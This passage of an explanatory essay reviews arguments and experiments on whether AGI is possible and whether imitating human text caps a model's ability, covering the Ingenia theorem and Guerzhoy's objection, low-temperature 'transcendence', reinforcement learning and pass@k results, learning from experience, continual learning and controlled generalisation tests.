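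Simon finds an ambiguity in the word "emulate", which can mean copying one particular thing or producing a realistic example of its kind. Predicting where a particular hurricane will reach land requires a very accurate model of that storm, but simulating a realistic hurricane does not, and existing simulations already do it reasonably well. Similarly, an AGI doesn't have to duplicate any particular person. Rapaport adds that human intelligence covers a range, and that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it.

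A defender could still make the weaker claim that a machine must have the seven features itself. Simon doubts this, because the aim is human-level intelligence, not human-level complexity. He also thinks some computer systems may already have these features. In Conway's Game of Life, for instance, simple rules for turning grid squares on and off produce very intricate behaviour. He suggests the same may be true of neural networks during training, when the parameters keep changing and small differences can lead to different results.

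### Coping with a complex world

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is about the environment an AGI would have to operate in, which includes other complex systems such as weather, markets and conversations. An AI system is a model fitted to past data, so they conclude that it cannot handle an environment that keeps changing. Saba illustrates this with self-driving cars. If enough of them are on the road, they may change how traffic behaves, and the data used to train them will no longer describe it.

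Simon replies that people do not cope with complex systems as well as this argument supposes. No one can reliably beat the stock market, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are flawed computer models. A machine can use rough models too, and if they aren't good enough for coping, people can't cope either. An AGI doesn't have to do better than people. The same point applies to self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith say the cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport thinks it would be enough for them to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

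ChatGPT is also evidence against one of the book's more specific claims. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. The first edition appeared in August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT was released. By the summer of 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, although he denied that it understood them.

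The argument works better against the hope some people have of living on after death as a computer copy of their own brain, because it matters a great deal to them whether the copy behaves as they would have done. If the brain is chaotic, the copy will soon diverge from the original. Simon thinks this makes it harder to claim that a person could survive in that form, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. Saba's traffic example raises a fair concern about systems that stop learning when their training ends. But a system that kept learning could adjust to the new traffic, so the example gives no reason to think AGI impossible.

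### Makeism

The second proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, but deny that this makes it feasible to build a human-like mind. They want others in their fields to stop treating AI systems as models of human thought.

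They call the view they oppose "makeism", and divide it into three claims:

- (a) It is possible to build cognition in a computer.
- (b) Building it is enough to be able to explain it.
- (c) Building it is necessary for explaining it.

All makeists accept (b), and some also accept (c), which is close to Feynman's "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Claim (b) resembles the first premise of the understanding argument, since both say that whoever makes a thing understands it. But critics of the AI companies expect the understanding to come before the machine is built, while makeists expect to get it from the finished machine.

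Van Rooij and Guest argued against (b) again in 2026. According to Radboud University, where they work, they compared AI systems that predict what people will do to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Both can be accurate without explaining anything. This is a good argument against (b), but it isn't a problem for AI companies, because they can build a useful machine without explaining human thought. The 2024 theorem is a problem for them, because it is supposed to show that (a) is false.

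### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Her data contain no errors, she can collect as many examples as she has time for, and she can use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it, b. The situation is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complex situations can be. 𝒟 is the probability distribution from which the examples come. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

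Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

In words, when given a situation drawn from 𝒟, the program must choose a human-like behaviour more often than a program that picks at random, by at least ε(n). Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a probability of at least δ(n).

Suppose a colleague sneezes, and two of the eight possible behaviours are human-like: saying "bless you" and offering a tissue. Picking at random gives a human-like response 25% of the time. If ε is 0.01 and every situation has two human-like behaviours out of eight, the program needs to give a human-like response only 26% of the time.

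The margin ε(n) and the success rate δ(n) can both be very small, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed number d, they don't fall below 1/n^d when n is large. With n = 100 and d = 2, for example, 1/n^d is one in ten thousand. By contrast, 1/2^n is negligible, and with n = 100 it is less than one in 10³⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this requirement very low. They argue that if Dr. Ingenia can't meet it under ideal conditions, real engineers with messy data from the internet have no chance of building an AGI.

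### What NP-hardness means

Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests at three large tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. If a friend gives her a seating plan, she can check it in a few minutes. But finding one herself may be very hard, since there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign the guests to the tables.

Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³ for a problem of size n. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, as with the seating plan. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. The seating problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists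 believe that none exists, but no one has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this belief when they call a problem intractable.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the usual belief is right, no method is fast for every guest list, but many lists are easy. If no guest has quarrelled with more than two others, the host can seat people one at a time in any order, because at least one of the three tables will always be free of each guest's enemies.

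### The proof, step by step

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Imagine a sealed box that keeps printing a string x of n binary digits, followed by a single digit y, which is 0 or 1. You know in advance that one of two things is true:

1. An efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of length at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

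With n = 10,000 and c = 0.5, the second case allows a program to beat a coin toss by at most one in 2¹⁰⁰, which is negligible in practice. The problem is to find out which case you are in. This is hard even though the two cases are so far apart, because a short program can produce digits that look completely random to anyone who doesn't know it, and there are far too many short programs to try them all. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, if the proof may use random choices. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from his work.

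They then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Assume that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any box from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour that goes with it, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and only one is right, so chance is now 1/2.
3. Run M on examples from the box. It returns a program.
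4. Test this program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, because M may fail on most runs, and keep the program with the best score.
6. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

Suppose M succeeds on only one run in a hundred and its successful programs are right 51% of the time. In case 1, the probability that all 500 runs fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A few hundred thousand fresh examples per run are enough to tell 51% from 50%. In case 2, no program of the permitted length can do noticeably better than chance, so a good score is very unlikely. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer.

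Each step is fast, and so is the whole procedure. But a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance would give us fast solutions to every problem in NP, which hardly anyone believes is possible. So M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that may look human-like but go wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because quickly making the parts and quickly putting them together would itself be a fast method for building the whole.

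### Guerzhoy's objection

The trouble is in step 2, where the proof gives M data from an arbitrary box, although Dr. Ingenia wanted a method that learns from human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that 𝒟 stands for human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly when they prove the theorem. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on the boxes, and we would learn nothing about AGI from that failure.

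He shows that the proof, if sound, would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large labelled collection, changes none of the steps, so learning to label those photographs ought to be intractable. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same proof would apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

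The theorem does show that no fast method can learn from every distribution. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains the older argument, which uses functions from cryptography that are easy to compute but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. By definition, nobody can learn such a function quickly from examples. The same paper says that basing results about learning on NP-hardness is difficult, because learning is about typical cases and NP-hardness is about the worst case. To apply the theorem to AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and they have not done so.

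The theorem also doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, although they claim it does. They made Dr. Ingenia's work easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard for success, but harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the distributions to ones that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this as significant. Guerzhoy replies that the restriction still allows much that no human would ever do, including producing strings of gibberish. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem as an established result and did not discuss his objection.

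### Whether anyone could repair the proof

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to a better proof, though he doesn't claim that such a proof is impossible. The first is that it would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour. Human behaviour clearly has a lot of structure, since people mostly speak in grammatical sentences and move chess pieces according to the rules. A proof would have to show that this behaviour is hard to learn despite its structure, and nobody knows how to write that structure down.

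One could try to avoid this by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow procedures for calculation, some of which produce results that look random. But people can hold only a few things in mind, so they usually do long calculations on paper. The task may become much easier to learn if the data include the paper, and may be unfair if they don't. Suppose, for example, that someone encrypts messages by adding random digits from a secret pad, using each digit only once. No machine can learn to predict the encrypted text, but no person without the pad can either, and we don't usually count that against people's general intelligence.

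The last obstacle is that every real learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it finds some kinds of patterns more easily than others. One example is the built-in rule about position that Brooks pointed to in image-recognition networks. A proof that AGI is intractable would have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Children are some evidence that such a bias can exist, since they learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, even though the examples they learn from are far from perfect. Evolution has shaped their brains for this, and an engineer might not find an equally good starting point, but the Ingenia theorem gives no reason to think that she can't.

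The theorem still implies that no practical method will learn everything, so a builder needs one whose bias fits the behaviour she wants to reproduce. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them on this point.

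## Whether imitating human text limits a system to human ability

Neither of the claimed proofs shows that a language model cannot surpass the people who wrote its training text, but there is a simpler reason to expect this limit. An art student who learns only by copying her teacher's drawings may come to draw as well as the teacher, but it is hard to see how copying could make her draw better than the teacher. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so the same limit seems to apply.

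### What a perfect predictor would have to know

The loss that pretraining reduces is the sum of two quantities:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P is the true probability of each possible next token in human writing, and Q is the probability the model assigns to it. The cross-entropy, H(P, Q), is the loss. The entropy of the text, H(P), measures how unpredictable the writers are. The divergence, D(P‖Q), is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities.

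If people continue "The cat slept on the" with "sofa" half the time, and with "bed" and "roof" a quarter of the time each, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that gives the three words probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, in that order, has a loss of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy depends on what people write. The divergence reaches zero when the model's probabilities exactly match how often people write each word.

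A perfect predictor of human text would also be a perfect imitator. Text sampled from the predictor's probabilities would be indistinguishable from human writing and contain as many mistakes. But working out the right probabilities from all the preceding text can take more skill than the writer needed.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting someone can be harder than doing what she does. His example is a list in which each number is followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list might have picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and written down 8,633, 89, 97. The predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the 89. For primes with hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Yudkowsky doesn't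 expect a language model to manage this either.

More ordinary text has the same property. A chemist measures a melting point and reports it in her paper, but the predictor has to predict the result from her description of the experiment. Mistakes can also be hard to predict. If a child writes that 7 × 8 is 54, a good predictor has to know both the right answer and how this child tends to go wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who guesses which errors her character would make and can play them convincingly without being as error-prone herself.

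He goes further and calls it a mathematical truth that the model's task is harder than being human. Several commenters agreed that human ability isn't a ceiling for the model but rejected this further claim, because the tasks people face have no ceiling either. Predicting exactly what one's eyes will register next, for example, would take far more than human ability, and people get by with much less. The claim holds only if it compares perfect prediction with ordinary human performance. Better prediction still lowers the loss after a model has reached human level, which is enough to answer the argument from the art student, although it doesn't show that training will take a model past that level. Lines of text that take superhuman skill to predict affect the loss as little as the rare mistakes in Branwen's argument, and no practical model could predict some of them.

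The actress example illustrates a second obstacle. A base model that continues the child's homework should write 54, even if it could work out 56. So a model might know more than the people who wrote its training text but rarely show it, unless someone uses it in a way that draws that knowledge out.

### Beating the people one imitates

The easiest way to do this is to change how software picks from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures increase the probability of whatever was already most probable.

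If 40% of players find the right move in a chess position and 10% choose each of six wrong moves, an accurate imitator gives the moves the same probabilities, so at temperature 1 it is right 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities, which gives the right move a weight of 0.16 and the wrong moves a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The imitator is then right 0.16/0.22, or about 73%, of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, its accuracy approaches 100%.

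Now let the other 60% of players all make the same mistake. Lowering the temperature then makes the imitator worse.

| Temperature | Right, if errors scatter over six moves | Right, if everyone shares one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature in effect lets the players vote on each move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that without a low temperature, an ideal imitator can't beat the best person it learned from, at least if each person is equally likely to have supplied any given example. At temperature 1, it performs only as well as they do on average.

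Voting also helps when people are good at different things. One player might always find the right move in the opening but pick randomly among ten moves, one of them right, in the endgame, while another does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, each player is right 55% of the time. But in every position the right move gets all of one player's vote and a tenth of the other's, while each wrong move gets at most a tenth of a vote, so the low-temperature imitator is right every time.

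Zhang and colleagues tested this on real players' games by training small transformers, with 50 million parameters, on written moves from the chess website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model, and gave it neither a board nor the rules. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

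At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. For the weakest model, the low temperature raised the chance of winning, estimated using Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. This suggests that voting helped mainly by removing occasional blunders.

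Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players were too similar. In positions that came up often, the 1500 group's choice of move varied less than the 1300 group's, which varied less than the 1000 group's. Random mistakes may roughly explain the gap between a 1000 player and a 1500 player, but not the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. This is what one would expect from the second column of the table, although three models are not many to base an explanation on.

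*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a 2025 follow-up led by Natalie Abreu, separated this removal of errors from two other ways a model can outdo its sources. The model can learn which source to trust on which subject, or combine what different sources know. If one person writes that Mira's sister is called Ana and another writes that Ana lives in Lisbon, a model trained on both could say where Mira's sister lives, although neither writer could. Abreu's team studied these effects with simulated experts who each knew part of an invented world.

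So a system that only imitates can beat every individual it imitates, but it is harder to see how it could beat all of them together. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Voting can't produce a move that nobody plays, and it makes results worse where most people are wrong.

### What reinforcement learning might only bring to the surface

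Reinforcement learning can correct an error that many people share, because a checker tests whether an answer is correct, regardless of how many people agree with it. If 60% of a model's attempts repeat the popular mistake and 40% are right, training rewards the 40% until the right answer becomes the usual one. This would also work if only one attempt in a hundred were right. But at least one attempt has to be right, so reinforcement learning may only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

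Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance p of solving a problem on each try is 1%, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Someone who let the model try once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. If training then raised p to 90%, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although the base model could usually solve the problem within 256 tries.

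Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared many models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics and tested it on 821 similar problems kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
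|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely to succeed at the first try, but given enough tries it solved fewer problems than the base model it was trained from. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training had apparently made the model rely more on the approaches it already used most, and less on rarer ones that sometimes worked. On a similar list of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

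In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, and found that for most of them the base model had produced at least one sound argument. But one of the two solutions they print as correct, to a problem about how many residents of a town own all of four things, contains two errors that cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, which still gives the correct answer of 73. The results for programming followed the same pattern, though, and a program is much less likely to pass all its tests by luck.

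*What Broke & Why*, a set of practical lessons from late 2026, reports a smaller effect of the same kind. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64 attempts. Solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems would give those last two figures, so the fall may amount to a single problem.

What these comparisons mean depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. But a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write the answer to any problem that has one, as would a model with random parameters. Comparing capability boundaries therefore makes sense only for a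 feasible number of attempts, and a model may improve a good deal in practice if its chance of solving a problem on each attempt rises from one in a billion to one in ten.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they found is what the base model can already produce, not human ability. A base model that wrote a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture once in a thousand attempts would already have surpassed people, provided a program could recognise the proof.

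### Evidence that training adds new skills

In the 2025 paper ProRL, a group at Nvidia led by Mingjie Liu argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many times it tried.

The way these algorithms assign credit explains why more training may not be enough. A common one, GRPO, makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a score:

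(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, all eight attempts fail in more than 99% of groups.

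Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding a little imitation training. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model had solved only after many attempts and ten that it had narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to those twenty, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new approaches came from the teacher, so this is evidence for combining the two kinds of training. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a small model's pass@k rose at every k when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. This is unexpected if imitation is the limit and reinforcement learning is the way past it.

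Partial credit can also help. In an experiment from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a particular film quotation about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete matches failed, but rewarding progress towards the target raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours, but the quotation was already within the base model's reach. By the formula above, a behaviour with a probability of 0.5% appears at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time. The reward also revealed the answer piece by piece.

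Claims about agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need similar care. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after training, a search agent's best of 2 attempts beat the base model's best of 16, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. Greater reliability could produce the same result. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it has an 84% chance of doing so in 2.

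*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) is more persuasive, because it compares trained models with their base models as the number of attempts grows. The trained models stayed ahead with three training algorithms, on tasks that included programming and crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Yue and colleagues had suggested that tasks like these, where a model acts, gets the result and acts again, might give different results from tasks that call for a single answer.

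On long tasks, the distinction between becoming more reliable and gaining an ability partly disappears. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task in only 0.08% of attempts and has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but it could rarely complete the whole task.

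Other experiments test whether training teaches a model to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and new forms of calculation. They did better with balanced forms such as (a + b) × (c − d) than with nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

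Researchers disagree about how much the model needs to start with. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended chains from two parts to as many as five, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without them, it made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges a tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

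Reinforcement learning has had the least encouraging results on problems that need a different strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, it greatly improved the skills that models were trained on, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the familiar method no longer worked. Together, these experiments support the view that reinforcement learning makes skills reliable and often helps models combine them, but the evidence that it produces new methods is much weaker. Nearly all of the evidence, however, comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and from training runs that a university can afford.

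### The case for learning from experience

David Silver of Google DeepMind and Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" favoured learning over built-in knowledge, think that progress now requires a different source of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that training on human writing has produced very general systems, but they think this source is running out. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They want agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards that come from the world. For example, an assistant that helps someone sleep better could learn from measurements of her sleep, without anyone having to judge its advice in advance.

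Their argument applies to the shared error in the table. A system that had learned to imitate the physicists of 300 years ago would have explained everything in Newton's terms. Only observations could have corrected this error, because no vote among those physicists would have produced relativity, and a human judge of the time would have marked relativity wrong.

Silver's own work provides the best evidence that a system can surpass people by learning from experience. In 2017 his team at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without any human games. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

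Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play a whole game in seconds and the rules determine who won. A test of a new drug can take years, and an agent can't start with random actions on patients. The argument is also stronger for some fields than for others. Reasoning about existing text can't settle how an untested drug affects the liver, so somebody has to observe it. A new theorem, however, follows from axioms that are already in the text, so finding it may take an enormous amount of trial and error but no new facts about the world.

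Current systems already do some of what Silver and Sutton ask for. They learn from experience through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though this experience is narrow and usually ends when the company releases the model.

### Whether a system can imitate learning itself

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a program that learns to play the video game Breakout, starting with random parameters and updating them a million times as it improves. A transformer learns to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and then its own parameters stay fixed. The transformer may be able to play as the program did at some stage, but Byrnes doubts that it could go on improving as the program would have done. To do so, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter updates using only the temporary numbers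 it calculates as it runs.

Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today, and as he would be after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, since the training data includes text by people who know that mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the years-long process by which Joe would develop a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would search over every possible program, including the one that describes how Joe learns. A practical transformer can represent only a tiny fraction of those programs.

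In the comments, he proposes a test. Someone would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read during a conversation. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject. One can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices, and a transformer has only a limited number of layers to work through such a sequence before producing the next token. A human student would also find page 200 unintelligible at first, but her brain changes as she works through the earlier pages.

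One commenter gives the best reply, which is that a model doesn't have to understand everything in a single pass, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. It could work out what a matrix is, write itself a short explanation, and build on that when it gets to matrix multiplication. Reinforcement learning could reward the notes that turn out to help. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook pages, which the model has to read afresh each time with the same parameters. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thinks a model might learn to write explanations that suit it better than any textbook.

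The reply shows that the number of layers isn't a strict limit, but it leaves open whether notes can replace parameter changes for a subject as deep as linear algebra. For many practical purposes, notes may not have to. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and better use of long documents will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Byrnes himself says his argument doesn't rule out language models leading to superintelligence.

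Developers could also let the parameters change. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so that the model can later use what it learned without seeing the demonstration. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning in a satisfying way in 2026, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its absence was a major obstacle.

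Byrnes would credit anything a model learned through such updates to the code that performs them, and not to imitation.

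## Controlled tests of generalisation

The arguments about imitation do not settle how far it can generalise in practice. Experiments can partly answer this if researchers know what the training data contained, or change a task so that the data probably did not cover it. But researchers mean different things by "beyond the training data", and results that seem to conflict often concern different kinds of novelty.

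### A ladder of generalisation

Suppose a system's training text contains only sums and products of two-digit numbers, and the sum 47 + 38 happens to be missing. The same two numbers can then be used in tests that are less and less like the training text.

| What is new | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | 47 + 38 | 85 |
| The combination of skills | (47 + 38) × 16 | 1,360 |
| The length | 47 + 38 + 47 + 38 and so on, up to 100 numbers | 4,250 |
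| The rule | 47 + 38 in base 9 | 86 |
| The field | The third angle of a triangle with angles of 47° and 38°, given a page of definitions from geometry | 95° |

In base 9, you carry at nine instead of ten. Seven plus eight is fifteen, which is one nine and six, so you write 6 and carry 1.

A system that had memorised a table of sums would fail even the new instance. One that had learned to add column by column could solve the new instance and, if it made no mistakes, the sum of 100 numbers. To add in base 9, it would also need to treat the number at which it carries, normally ten, as variable.

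The order of the ladder is only approximate, because it depends on the training text. Programmers often write numbers in base 16, so a model trained on the internet may do better on sums in base 16 than on a very long sum in base 10.

### Familiar tasks with altered details

Many early tests used altered tasks, because researchers can make these without seeing a company's training data. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models eleven familiar tasks and altered versions of them, such as addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did consistently worse on the altered versions, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many mistakes in base 9.

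Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a system has only memorised. It does suggest that the model's skill at addition was partly specific to base 10.

*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, kept the rule the same and varied how probable the answer was. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The procedure is identical in both cases, so a system that followed it would do equally well. When the team repeated the test in 2024 on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length in writing, the model did far better, but a gap remained, with 92% success on likely messages and 47% on unlikely ones.

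GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. This alone lowered the scores of most models, though the strongest ones dropped only slightly. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores more, by over 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and 17.5 for o1-preview. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and gave 185. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so using every number usually works, but it fails when one is irrelevant. The stronger models were less prone to this mistake.

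### New combinations in models trained from scratch

Researchers have to choose a model's training data to find out exactly what the model can do with it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial task with strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns LAMP into YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns LAMP into AMPL. In a typical training example, the model applied two operations and wrote down the intermediate string, as models do when they reason in writing.

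The models were right every time on pairs of operations from the training data. The team then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. Accuracy fell to 0.01%. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly but got the final answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models fell back on the most similar pair they had seen. Given LAMP, a model that did this would write AMPL and then NZCY instead of the correct answer, MPLA.

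In another test, the models learned the two operations in one order and had to carry them out in the other. The order makes no difference to the result, and the models always gave the right answer, but their written steps were wrong each time because they followed the order from training. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters until they had four.

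The paper supports its view with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows

B is the largest possible error on a single case, and Δ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test cases could never have occurred in training, as with the missing pair, Δ is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is at most 2B or a little more. Since no error can exceed B, this is true of any program, including one that carried out every pair perfectly. The theorem therefore allows models to fail on new combinations but gives no reason to expect them to.

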